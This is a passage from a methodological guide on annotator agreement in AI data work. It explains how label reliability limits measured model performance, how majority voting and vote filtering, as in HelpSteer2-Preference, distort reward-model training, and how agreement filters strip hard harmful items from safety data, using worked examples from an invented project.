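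A single ceiling for the whole collection can be as misleading as a single agreement figure. Suppose the mean ratings have a reliability of 0.81 in a general slice and 0.36 in a high-risk slice, so the ceilings on a model's correlation with them are 0.90 and 0.60. A model that correlates at 0.57 with the ratings in both slices has reached 63% of the ceiling in the general slice and 95% in the high-risk one. Improving the model would help with the general items, but developers would need better labels to measure further progress on the high-risk items.

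The ICC used for a ceiling has to match how the project collected the ratings. If the same people rated every item, constant differences in their strictness don't lower a correlation, so the ICC shouldn't count them as error. The psychiatrists' published values do count these differences as error, so they would give a ceiling that is too low.

Labels such as "harmful" and "safe" have a similar limit. In the sample report, annotators agree 88% of the time on the English medical slice and 75% on the Nepali one. If two annotators are equally accurate and err independently, these rates mean that each is right about 94% of the time in English and 85% in Nepali. A perfect model tested against one annotator's labels would get those same scores, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model is worse in Nepali. When annotators make the same mistakes, their agreement rises and so does this estimated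 limit, even though the labels are no more accurate.

### What a reward model learns from split votes

*Diverging Preferences* reported in 2024 that standard reward models score pairs that divide annotators in much the same way as pairs on which all annotators agree. The way projects combine votes before training can cause this. Suppose 70% of people prefer the more detailed response in a large group of similar pairs, and three people vote on each pair. The table applies the reward-model formula to three kinds of training label.

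| The project trains on | Detailed response recorded as better | Reward gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual vote | 70% | 0.85 |
| The majority of three votes | 78% | 1.29 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 93% | 2.54 |

Only training on the individual votes gives the right gap. Majority voting exaggerates it, and keeping only the unanimous pairs triples it, because a unanimous vote for the less popular response is rare. Soft labels, which record the share of votes for each response, have the same effect as training on every vote. With three votes per pair, each share is a very rough estimate, but the errors average out over many similar pairs.

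Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, filtered their votes before training. Three to five annotators compared each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers then processed the votes in three steps:

1. Keep the three votes that are most alike.
2. Drop the pair if these three span more than two points. This removed 10% of pairs.
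3. Average the three votes, round the result and drop the pair if it is 0. This applied to 22% of pairs.

Filtering removed roughly 30% of the pairs, leaving 7,118. Because annotators could not vote 0, step 3 removes exactly those remaining pairs whose three kept votes disagree about which response is better. The reward model's data therefore includes no such pairs.

The weighted kappa before step 2, 0.489, is a better estimate of how consistently people made these comparisons than the later values. Kappa rose to 0.843 after step 2 and 0.878 after step 3, which Wang and colleagues regard as a sign of good reliability. But keeping the three most similar of five votes would give perfect agreement even if people chose between two responses by tossing a coin, because at least three of them would always match.

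Dropping outliers can also remove the votes of annotators who noticed a problem. Suppose two of five annotators see that response 2 contains a wrong dose and vote −3, while the other three like its detail and vote +1. The procedure keeps the three matching votes and records response 2 as slightly better, with no sign of disagreement. The mean of all five votes would have favoured response 1.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to strong preferences. Multiplying each pair's training loss by the strength of the preference raised the score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 91.5 to 92.7. Another method, which requires a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, left the overall score at 91.5 but raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6. The researchers trained all these models on the filtered pairs, so comparing them can't show whether filtering helped.

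### Does filtering remove the hard slices?

Suppose the invented project trains a safety classifier only on items that both annotators gave the same label. Its sample report contains enough information to work out how this filter would affect each slice.

| Slice | Items removed | Items that at least one annotator flagged as harmful | Flagged items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, general, low risk | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 60 | 40 (67%) |
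| English, medical, high risk | 36 of 300 (12%) | 118 | 36 (31%) |
| Nepali, general, low risk | 12 of 200 (6%) | 16 | 12 (75%) |
| Nepali, medical, high risk | 15 of 60 (25%) | 27 | 15 (56%) |
| All items | 103 of 1,560 (7%) | 221 | 103 (47%) |

The filter removes only 7% of the data but almost half of the items that any annotator considered harmful. It also removes a quarter of the Nepali medical slice, which was already the smallest. Some of the removed items were wrongly marked as harmful, and discarding those improves the training data. But a harmful item that one annotator missed is probably harder to recognise than one that both caught, so the classifier would learn mainly from the obvious cases. The share of data lost will differ in a real project, and a team can measure it by making the same table before discarding anything. Sending the items the filter would remove to an adjudicator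 costs more but keeps the difficult ones.

Filtering a test set hides weaknesses in a similar way. Suppose a model, scored against adjudicated labels, is right on 95% of the items annotators agree on and 70% of the items they split on. It scores 94% on the English general slice and 89% on the Nepali medical slice, but 95% on both if the project tests only on agreed items.

### What a low figure justifies

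A project can respond to low agreement by collecting more votes, but only up to a practical limit. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender capped their collection at 25 ratings per drawing. By their formula, 25 ratings reach the target reliability of 0.75 only if a single rating has a reliability of at least 0.11. If a single rating is less reliable than that, or if extra votes would repeat a shared mistake, the project needs a different remedy. Several rows of the table can apply to the same slice.

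| What the project finds in the slice | What this justifies | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Few double-labelled items and a wide interval | Second labels on more items | It is too early to blame the annotators or the guidelines |
| High observed agreement but low kappa, with one label rare | Extra items likely to have the rare label | Report them separately, because they change the label shares |
| Annotators contradict their own earlier labels without a pattern | More votes per item, combined into a mean or majority | Shared mistakes remain |
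| Many splits come from the same missing rule | New guidelines, and new labels for the affected items | Measure agreement again on items nobody has discussed |
| Annotators fail items with known answers | Training or other annotators | First check that the answers are right |
| Annotators can't see information they need | More context, or annotators who can read the source | Low agreement says little about their skill |
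| Annotators hold stable, reasoned differences of values | Soft labels or a stated policy | The shares depend on whom the project recruited |
| A model judge matches people, but people barely match each other | Better human labels before anyone relies on the judge | A judge that always gives the common label may do as well |
| No qualified annotators, or no remedy has worked | No claim about model quality in that slice | A good overall figure doesn't fill the gap |
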